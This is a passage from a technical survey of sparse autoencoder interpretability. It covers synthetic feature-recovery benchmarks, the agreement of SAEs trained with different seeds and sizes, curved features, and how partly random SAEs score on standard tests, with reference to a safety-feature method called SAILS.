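In a test on synthetic data, researchers construct every activation as a sum of fixed directions, so the features are linear by design. The test can show how well an SAE finds such features, but not whether a language model has any.

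### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions to serve as features. The features activated independently, about 20 per input on average, with strengths that varied around 1. The researchers trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the number of features and the sparsity of the data. Misalignment therefore could not result from a shortage of latents or from correlations between features. For each feature, they recorded the highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction.

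When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any decoder direction. The three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally be considered reasonably good reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule of using exactly 20 latents on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They didn't test this explanation, and the data don't follow the rule, because the number of active features usually varies between about 15 and 25. BatchTopK lets the number of latents vary between inputs, so if anything it should have suited the data better.

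High explained variance is almost no evidence of recovery in this setup, because with 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, almost any activation is close to some combination of 20 of them. Suppose the directions were random and had nothing to do with the features. If we picked the direction closest to the activation, subtracted its contribution, and repeated this until we had used 20 directions, we would still capture 80% to 90% of the activation's squared length, by a rough calculation.

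In a second experiment, the features varied widely in frequency, to imitate the long-tailed activity of SAEs on language models. The most common were active on about 1 input in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 316,000. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka found a few more moderately frequent features but missed some of the most common ones.

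We calculate from the frequency distribution that the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity, and each is active on at least 1 input in 35. The most common 43% produce almost 99%, and each is active on at least 1 input in 1,100. If TopK recovered roughly the most common 43%, the features it missed contributed little more than 1% of the activity. The SAE had enough latents to learn all of the missed features too, but doing so would barely have reduced its loss.

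### SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) uses a larger dataset with more structure. It has 16,384 features, of which about 34 are active on an average input. The dataset arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, in which every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and only one of the four can be active at a time. The dataset also has weak random correlations between features.

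The SAEs have only 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect SAEs on language models to have fewer latents than the models have features. They trained each SAE on 200 million samples.

They measured decoder alignment with the MCC. They also tested each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is 1 only if both are perfect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report these averages over five training runs:

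| Type of SAE | MCC, L0 = 20 | MCC, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 20 | F1, L0 = 25 | Explained variance, L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The best average cosine, 0.79, is far below the 0.969 that the published SAILS bound requires for 16 perpendicular features. It is slightly above 0.73, where 16 decoder directions start to beat a single mean difference in the simple case. The averages for the ReLU SAEs are well below both thresholds. These are averages over 4,096 pairs, so a particular group of safety features could match better or worse.

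Some of the mismatch follows from the width. If an SAE has latents for exactly the 4,096 most common features, 1,696 parents have a latent while none of their four children does. Suppose the latent for such a parent is active exactly when the parent is, always at strength 1. The decoder direction with the lowest squared error is then the average activation on those inputs. If each child is present on a quarter of them, at the same strength as the parent, that average is

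$$p + \tfrac14(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$$

For perpendicular features, the decoder direction's cosine with $p$ is $1/\sqrt{1 + 4/16} \approx 0.89$. So a latent can detect its feature perfectly even when its decoder direction is 27 degrees off.

By the calculation above, perfect detection alone wouldn't correct the decoder directions, so a high F1 score is no substitute for a high MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes with the correct labels, and these had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports that Anthropic's model Claude later developed an SAE that matched the probes' score, mostly by running experiments on its own. The gap in detection was evidently not a fundamental limit, although a method tuned to one artificial dataset may not do as well on another.

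### Why Matryoshka matches best and Matching Pursuit doesn't

A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct its input from each of several nested portions of its latents, here the first 128, 512 and 2,048 as well as all 4,096. This encourages common, general features to appear first. If the dog latent is in the first portion and the labrador latent is added in a later one, the first portion can reconstruct a labrador only with the dog latent. Absorption would switch the dog latent off for labradors, which would increase the first portion's error. The nested losses therefore discourage absorption and make the labrador latent less likely to take on part of the dog direction.

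The F1 scores fit this explanation. The SAE's L0 should ideally be about 25, the average number of active features among the 4,096 most common. But BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs detect features better at an L0 of 20 than at 25, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to absorption. Matryoshka SAEs detect features better at 25. Their reconstruction is slightly worse than that of the other two because they are also trained to reconstruct the input from smaller portions of the dictionary.

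Matryoshka SAEs don't always do best. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK SAEs have a slightly higher MCC, probably because many Matryoshka latents are almost never active at low L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths much more variable, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the highest MCC, though they don't know why.

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. This gives it the best reconstruction in the table, but its F1 is about half that of the Matryoshka SAE. At an L0 of 25, about 17% of its latents have the same closest feature as another latent, compared with 0.1% for the Matryoshka SAE.

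Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced the discrepancy to superposition by changing the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and explained variance fell for every autoencoder type except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell.

The procedure can keep improving the reconstruction by using latents whose features aren't present. As a rough calculation, suppose the remainder of an activation is unrelated to any of the 4,096 latents. In 768 dimensions, the closest decoder direction will still have a cosine of about 0.13 with the remainder by chance, so subtracting that latent's contribution removes nearly 2% of the remaining squared length. In 256 dimensions, the chance cosine is about 0.23 and each step removes about 5%.

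### Why the two designs give different results

BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered under a tenth of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' test but had an average cosine of about 0.75 in SynthSAEBench. Part of the difference is that Korznikov and colleagues score every feature, whereas SynthSAEBench's MCC covers only 4,096 matched pairs and leaves out the other 12,288 features.

The 100-dimensional space is also much more crowded than SynthSAEBench's 768-dimensional space. Suppose an SAE reads each feature by taking the inner product of the activation with the feature's true direction, and every active feature has strength 1. Random overlaps with the active features add noise to each reading, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ in Korznikov and colleagues' design and $\sqrt{34/768} \approx 0.21$ in SynthSAEBench. In the 100-dimensional data, about 40 inactive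 features per input would have readings above 1, twice the number of active features. In SynthSAEBench, there would be about one such reading per 60 inputs.

Crowding also makes it easier for a wrong dictionary to reconstruct activations well. The procedure captures 80% to 90% of an activation with 20 out of 3,200 random directions, but in 768 dimensions it would capture no more than about a third with 25 out of 4,096. The trained SAEs explain nearly 80% of the variance in that 768-dimensional setting, so they must have learned a good deal about the data, even if their directions are imprecise.

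Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench and averaged each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction. The ranking was almost the reverse of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. At an L0 of 20, the average was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. At an L0 of 100, it was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka.

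The two sets of runs can't have used the same width, because the TopK SAEs must have had more than 4,096 latents. If 4,096 latents had to cover 16,384 perpendicular features, each would cover four on average, and a latent midway between four perpendicular features has a cosine of only 0.5 with each. Small overlaps between the features could raise the average somewhat, but not to 0.83. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also modified the Matryoshka training to reduce the number of inactive latents. The results don't support choosing one type of SAE for its decoder alignment without testing it at the intended width and L0.

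### Rare features and safety

General web text contains a lot of violence and crime but few requests for help making a nerve agent, so features for such requests are probably rare in an SAE's training data. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs at strength $x$, leaving it out adds roughly $p\,x^2$ to the average squared error, provided nothing else in the dictionary represents it. Leaving out a feature that is active on 1 input in 100,000 therefore adds a thousandth as much error as leaving out an equally strong feature that is active on 1 input in 100. The rarer feature would have to be about 32 times as strong to add the same error.

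The long-tailed experiment suggests that this matters even when latents are plentiful. SynthSAEBench doesn't test features nearly as rare. Its least common features are designed to be active on about 1 input in 2,000, so each should occur around 100,000 times during training. These features have enough examples but lack a latent.

Benchmarks can leave out rare features too. Chanin tried to build a test on SynthSAEBench of whether one feature's influence can be removed from a classifier without losing another's. Every combination of the two features had to occur at least 100 times in 60,000 activations. Features outside the 4,096 most common never met this requirement, even when two were paired and an occurrence of either counted. The test therefore covered only common features.

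Missing a rare feature doesn't necessarily make the other latents less accurate. In the earlier parent-and-child example, if a general latent for harmful requests also covers a specific kind of harm that makes up 10% of its cases, its cosine with the general feature is still 0.994. Steering or training along that latent's direction could still affect the general feature. But monitoring for nerve agents rather than harm in general requires the specific direction, and there may be no latent that matches it.

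Changing the SAE's training data would help somewhat. Suppose a feature is active on 1 input in 100,000 in web text but on 1 in 50 in a collection of harmful conversations. If that collection makes up 5% of the training data, the feature's overall frequency rises to about 1 in 1,000. That is close to the lowest frequency at which TopK recovered features in the long-tailed experiment, but far below the lowest for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which was 1 in 35. These cut-offs come from one artificial dataset, so they are only illustrative. The added conversations would also make many safety features occur together, which could lead the SAE to mix them.

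### Whether the tests are too artificial or too easy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept much of the objection that language models don't resemble random vectors with made-up frequencies. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, so the benchmark's settings are partly guesses. Some concepts may not lie along single directions, and real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include.

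They defend the benchmark as a minimum requirement. SAEs assume linear features, so an SAE that fails when this assumption is exactly true is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that more realistic data could only make recovery harder. Their own test was easier than one on a real model because the features were independent, the activations contained no noise, and the SAEs had the correct width and L0.

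But synthetic data can also be harder than real activations. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and its estimated correct L0 at one layer is at least 200. If roughly that many features are active, the noise in each reading would be about $\sqrt{200/2304} \approx 0.29$, well below the 0.45 in Korznikov and colleagues' design, although with a million features, a few hundred inactive ones would still have readings above 1. Training can also arrange features to limit interference, as it did in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, whereas random directions overlap regardless of which features occur together. An SAE that fails on the 100-dimensional data might therefore do better on Gemma.

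Success on synthetic data doesn't necessarily carry over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues found that on Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with partly random, frozen weights stayed competitive with fully trained ones on standard tests. The same was true of the other SAE types. They conclude that TopK's near-perfect recovery was an artifact of the simplified data.

SynthSAEBench has better support as a model of real SAEs, because it reproduces several patterns found in language models. One, reported in *SAEBench*, is that Matryoshka SAEs do slightly worse than other types on some common measures but substantially better at separating concepts. Another is that supervised probes outperform SAEs. These matches are a reason to take the benchmark's comparisons seriously. But its cosines depend on the chosen settings, so an MCC of 0.79 on SynthSAEBench is not an estimate of decoder alignment in Gemma,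 which could be higher or lower.

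## Whether separately trained autoencoders agree

Researchers can't run the synthetic recovery tests on a language model, but they can train a second SAE on the same activations and check whether it learns the same directions. If the model has one true set of features and the two SAEs learn different directions, at most one of them has found that set. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering the true features.

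Neither agreement nor disagreement between SAEs proves whether a particular direction is right. If a model has far more features than either SAE has latents, the two SAEs could disagree because each found a different selection of true features. If absorption gives the lowest loss, every run may learn the same mixture of "dog" and "labrador".

We can work out what agreement implies about decoder alignment. Suppose two latents from different runs represent the same feature, and their decoder directions have a cosine of $c$ with each other. Their angles from the feature must add up to at least the angle between them, so the less accurate one is off by at least half that angle. Its cosine with the feature is therefore at most

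$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two runs' matching latents, and $\theta$ is the angle between each latent and the feature. If the two errors are equally large but unrelated (perpendicular to each other and to the feature), then $c = \cos^2\theta$, so each latent's cosine with the feature is $\sqrt c$. If both runs make the same error, $c$ is 1 however large that error is.

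| Cosine between the two latents | Highest possible cosine with the feature, less accurate latent | Cosine with the feature if the errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | 0.922 | 0.837 |
| 0.8 | 0.949 | 0.894 |
| 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.949 |
| 0.95 | 0.987 | 0.975 |

Most studies count two latents as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. This is far above chance, since nearest neighbours among SynthSAEBench's random directions have a cosine of about 0.15, so a match is good evidence that two runs found something in common. It is weak evidence that either run found it accurately. The published SAILS bound requires a cosine above 0.969 between latent and feature for each of 16 perpendicular features, and two latents that both meet this requirement for the same feature must have a cosine of at least 0.88 with each other.

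### Agreement between seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents by this test. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

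Adding seven more seeds on Pythia-160M still left about 35% of an SAE's latents without a partner in any of the other eight SAEs. If each latent had an independent 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would remain unmatched after eight comparisons, so largely the same latents fail to match each time. They could be rare features that most runs miss or mixtures peculiar to one run, and a good description isn't enough to tell which. For example, one unmatched latent was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, but its similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10.

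Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agreed less when they had more latents or more latents active at once, and agreed more after longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies found that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs. Absorption probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement, because using fewer active latents and training longer both make absorption worse but increase agreement. This is consistent with different runs making the same absorption errors.

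The number of active latents had a larger effect in a study of Pythia-70M by Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained three TopK SAEs at each sparsity level and called a latent stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. After a billion tokens, SAEs with 64 latents active at a time had 64% stable latents, compared with 56% for those with 128 active and 3% for those with 256. Most latents in the SAEs with 256 active were rarely or never used, but even among the rest, about 16% were stable. The activations have 512 dimensions, so an SAE that can use 256 latents at once has many ways to reconstruct them.

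Published agreement figures also depend on how a match is defined. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the average cosine with the nearest latent, the share of latents whose nearest cosine exceeds 0.7, and the stricter test of Paulo and Belrose. The same pair of SAEs can look much more alike under the 0.7 threshold than under Paulo and Belrose's test.

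Shared training conditions can also raise agreement. Paulo and Belrose trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues did the same, and note that this probably makes latents easier to match. The developers of Gemma Scope also told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed. SAILS uses Gemma Scope SAEs for its two Gemma models, so comparing these SAEs with one another would be a poor test of whether their directions depend on the seed.

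### Agreement between dictionary sizes

Changing the number of latents changes what they represent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents trained on GPT-2 small and two SAEs from Gemma Scope. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error fell when a latent carried information the smaller SAE had missed, and rose when it duplicated something already there.

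On GPT-2, adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one mostly reduced reconstruction error if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Adding latents with closer matches tended to increase the error. (The threshold for Gemma Scope was 0.4.) Replacing the smaller SAE's latents with their close matches from the larger SAE, however, improved reconstruction on average. The larger SAEs had therefore captured information that the smaller ones missed, and also represented some of the same information differently.

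Some of the new latents were combinations of old ones. Suppose a model has three colour features and three shape features. A small SAE can have six latents, one for each feature, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each colour-shape combination, and use only one for a blue square, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If the features are perpendicular and equally strong, the "blue square" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". The nine combined directions span only five of the six dimensions, because any weighted sum of them contains equal total amounts of colour and shape.

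Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke the direction of a latent for "Einstein" into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that larger SAEs don't converge on a set of indivisible units, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

The decomposition is weaker evidence about the language model than about the SAE. The model could have its own Einstein feature whose direction partly aligns with those of related concepts, and the second SAE would decompose it in the same way. But dictionary size still matters for SAILS, because a small SAE might have one general direction for dangerous instructions, while a large one might have separate directions for instructions about drugs, weapons and fraud, each of which also represents its topic.

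### Stable and unstable latents

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. The SAEs were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

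The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test ignores the encoder vectors.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off a random group of stable latents worsened both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. They used the larger number to compensate for unstable latents being active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. By these averages, it more than compensated, since four unstable latents together are active about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent.

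The two groups also responded to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents. For "phrase", the figures were 4% and 32%. A latent for requests to cause harm seems more like the stable group. But it would be rare in web text, and Barez and colleagues note that rare or context-specific latents tend to vary between seeds. Rare latents barely affect averages, so the small effect of unstable latents doesn't show that they are unimportant for safety.

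Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents were active, to test whether a stable latent's match was more than just the closest direction in the other run. The median correlation was 0.90 between a stable latent and its match, but at most 0.03 between the latent and its second-best match. So stable latents and their matches tended to be active together, as well as pointing in roughly the same direction.

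Lim and colleagues also predicted stability from a single SAE, using a classifier with six simple statistics that ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions were the most stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated ones to be. For SAILS, the stability of these latents helps, but their crowding may be a problem. If the features behind them are as close together as the latents are, $\sigma_0$ is small, and the required cosines rise.

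As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and nearly all the stable latents disappeared. Stability therefore depends on something the model learned. It still doesn't measure recovery, as their comparison of SAE types suggests:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
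| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations at several sparsity levels at once. ReLU SAEs were the most stable here, but in SynthSAEBench's main test their directions had the lowest average cosine similarity with the true features. TopK SAEs were also more stable with fewer active latents, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that having too few (too low an L0) produces directions that mix features. The experiments used different data, so the comparison is only suggestive. An SAE type could still easily be more consistent because separate training runs produce the same errors.

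### Whether agreement on the span is enough

SAILS starts from the span of decoder directions, so it doesn't need each direction to match a feature. Two SAEs could divide the same subspace among their latents differently and still give SAILS the same starting point. This is the best reply to the evidence that SAEs trained with different seeds disagree, and Gerasimov and colleagues' geometric results support it.

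They found that unstable latents don't point in arbitrary directions. Their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of vectors fills evenly, was 59% to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main axes of the unstable directions in one SAE also described the unstable directions in a second SAE almost as well as the second SAE's own axes did.

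A synthetic experiment showed how SAEs trained with different seeds could learn different latents. In a 32-dimensional space, the researchers placed 80 features in general directions and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. When many features share a plane, an SAE can learn different axes for it in each run.

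But rotation within the plane may not fully explain the instability. Four evenly spaced directions would give every direction in a plane a match of at least 0.7, so a reappearance rate of 25% suggests that the learned latents left parts of the plane uncovered or included components from outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results demonstrate a possible mechanism but don't prove that it produces every unstable latent in a real model.

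The reproducible subspace is also very large, with an effective rank of 59% to 65%, or about 450 to 500 dimensions. A 480-dimensional subspace contains on average 62% of the squared length of a random direction. Even if the reproducible subspace contained all 16 safety features, they would account for only 3% of its dimensions, however exactly it matched across seeds.

SAILS would then have to pick out the safety directions within this subspace, and the result again depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two perpendicular features, one for harmful instructions and one for chemistry vocabulary, span a plane. One SAE has a latent for each, so comparing safe with unsafe responses can select the first and leave out the second. Another SAE has the mixed pair from earlier, $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$. Selecting both latents recovers the whole plane, including the chemistry direction,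 which is unrelated to safety. Selecting one gives a direction 45 degrees from the harmful-instructions feature. The error under the measure in the SAILS theorem is 1 in both cases, even though the two SAEs span exactly the same plane.

Disagreement between autoencoders may matter less for other uses. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations and reports an average cosine of about 0.35 between matched directions from different SAE seeds. But by its measure, causal effects were similarly concentrated across separately trained networks. A claim about where in a network an effect arises may therefore still hold after a change of dictionary that would alter a fine-tuning adapter.

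### Features that need more than one direction

Some features may have no single correct direction to recover. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as adding days to a weekday.

A point on a circle needs two coordinates, but the choice of axes is arbitrary. An SAE with only positive strengths might represent the circle with $n$ evenly spaced decoder directions, and an SAE trained from another seed could learn the same set rotated. Each direction can then be up to $180°/n$ from the nearest one in the other SAE. With three directions, that can be 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5, which counts as a mismatch. With four, it is at most 45 degrees, so every latent has a match with a cosine above 0.7 even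 though the directions are arbitrary.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear account of features to include curved ones. They treat an activation as a sum of points on several low-dimensional curves or surfaces, with an ordinary feature direction as the simplest case. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found curved arrangements for concepts such as age, temperature and colour. When they gradually moved activations from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly.

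An SAE can represent such a feature with a small, fixed group of latents that serve as coordinates for the whole curve, or it can give each part of the curve its own latent. In artificial data, the result depended on sparsity. With very few active latents, the SAE broke the curves into pieces. With about four, small groups covered whole curves, and with more, many redundant latents became active together. SAEs on real models fell between the first two cases, with latents that covered overlapping regions of different sizes. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of its own research, gives the example of temperature, where one latent is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

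Bhalla and colleagues argue that if features are curved, we should expect autoencoders trained with different seeds to disagree, since many sets of latents can cover the same curve. They also prove that an ideal sparse code will use a fixed group of $k$ latents for a curve in a $k$-dimensional subspace if those latents span the subspace exactly, reconstruction is accurate, and all absolute cosines between decoder directions are below $1/(2k-1)$. The classical condition for a unique code sets the same limit. For four dimensions, the limit is 0.14, which even SynthSAEBench's random directions exceed, so the theorem applies only to unusually well-separated dictionaries.

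Curved features are less of a problem for a method that uses a span than for one that steers along a single latent, which can push activations off the curve. SAILS would still have to select latents from every part of the curve that mattered. As a hypothetical example, if a model represented the severity of harm along a curve and the training data contained only extreme requests, the selection could miss the latents for milder ones. Researchers also dispute how common curved features are. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges the claim that models represent weekdays in a circle. It replaces the weekday at the end of a text with each of the other six, to separate movement around the circle from shifts that the preceding words cause. If weekdays are better described as spokes, separate directions may represent them well.

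### Attempts to make SAEs agree

The simplest remedy is more training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They applied Paulo and Belrose's strict test, with these results on Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents shared with the reference | ReLU latents shared with the reference |
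|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, so it doesn't indicate when the directions have settled. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents, but the average cosine between matched decoder directions was only 0.45.

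These figures may overstate how much additional data helps independent runs agree. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same position in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. They prove that more data will make runs agree, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions have the same directions and that training finds one. With independent starting weights, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share on GPT-2 fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

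Aligned training changes the SAE instead. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, noticed that a latent's encoder-decoder agreement tends to be either high or close to zero. Latents with higher agreement were more likely to have a close match in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65). Their method fixes the inner product at exactly 1 for every latent. If $d$ is the decoder direction and $z$ is a freely trainable vector, the encoder vector is

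$$e = z + \frac{1 - z\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

Multiplying both sides by $d$ gives $e \cdot d = 1$. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, this reduced the share that were never active from about 20% to almost zero. It also improved reconstruction, and decoder directions from different seeds were closer together throughout training.

But the encoder and decoder can agree without the decoder directions matching the model's features. A latent halfway between two features can satisfy the constraint perfectly, and better agreement between seeds doesn't rule out such mixtures. Archetypal SAEs, an earlier design, build decoder directions from examples in the data. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this design's apparent stability to runs that shared the same starting points.

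Another option is to allow negative strengths, which raised agreement from 0.81 to 0.87 in Nelson and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M. If the errors were unrelated and all latents were equally accurate, decoder alignment would have risen from about 0.90 to 0.93, still short of 0.969. The change had a larger effect on which latents were active. For the same input, the overlap between the two SAEs' sets of active latents rose from 0.40 to 0.63, where 1 means identical sets. This matters for SAILS, which selects latents by their activity. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two SAEs with identical decoder directions and equally good reconstruction can still activate different latents.

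Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from up to 96 SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Pooling thus avoided the loss of explained variance that came with ReLU SAEs, but it requires training several SAEs first.

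The pooled SAE scored slightly higher on standard tests of detecting known concepts with one latent (0.673 vs. 0.656) and of whether its latents can be described (0.850 vs. 0.818). It scored slightly lower on two tests of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept (0.258 vs. 0.269 and 0.090 vs. 0.107). Some of its latents also became less stable during the final training, which suggests that directions found in only some runs can help reconstruction. If one of those directions represented a rare kind of harmful request, selecting latents by how often they reappear could remove it from the dictionary.

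## What random directions score on the standard tests

Agreement between training runs can't show whether a decoder direction is right, so researchers also judge SAEs by substitute tests, such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations or how easily people can describe its latents. Researchers can check these tests by running them on SAEs that can't have learned the features properly because some of their weights are random. On several tests, these SAEs score nearly as well as normal ones. Two of the four most common tests don't use the decoder directions at all.

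### The four tests

Explained variance, the reconstruction measure used in earlier sections, is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation and 1 for an SAE that reproduces every activation exactly.

In automated interpretability, one language model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description of the latent. A second model is given only this description and some new texts, and predicts which texts activate the latent. If half of the new texts activate it, random guessing scores 0.5.

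Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as whether a product review is positive. It finds the latent whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. A common variant uses the top five latents. SAILS ranks latents by the same kind of difference.

RAVEL tests causal editing. When a model processes a sentence about Paris, the test replaces some of the latents' values for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", decodes the result, and puts it back into the model. A trained mask selects which latents to replace. If the edit targets the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

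### Three partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic data showed that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery, also trained three kinds of partly random SAE on language models:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move each direction, but only as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
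- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder vectors, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents on Gemma and 131,072 on Llama, and each was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma.

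| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, directions fitted to the data's covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

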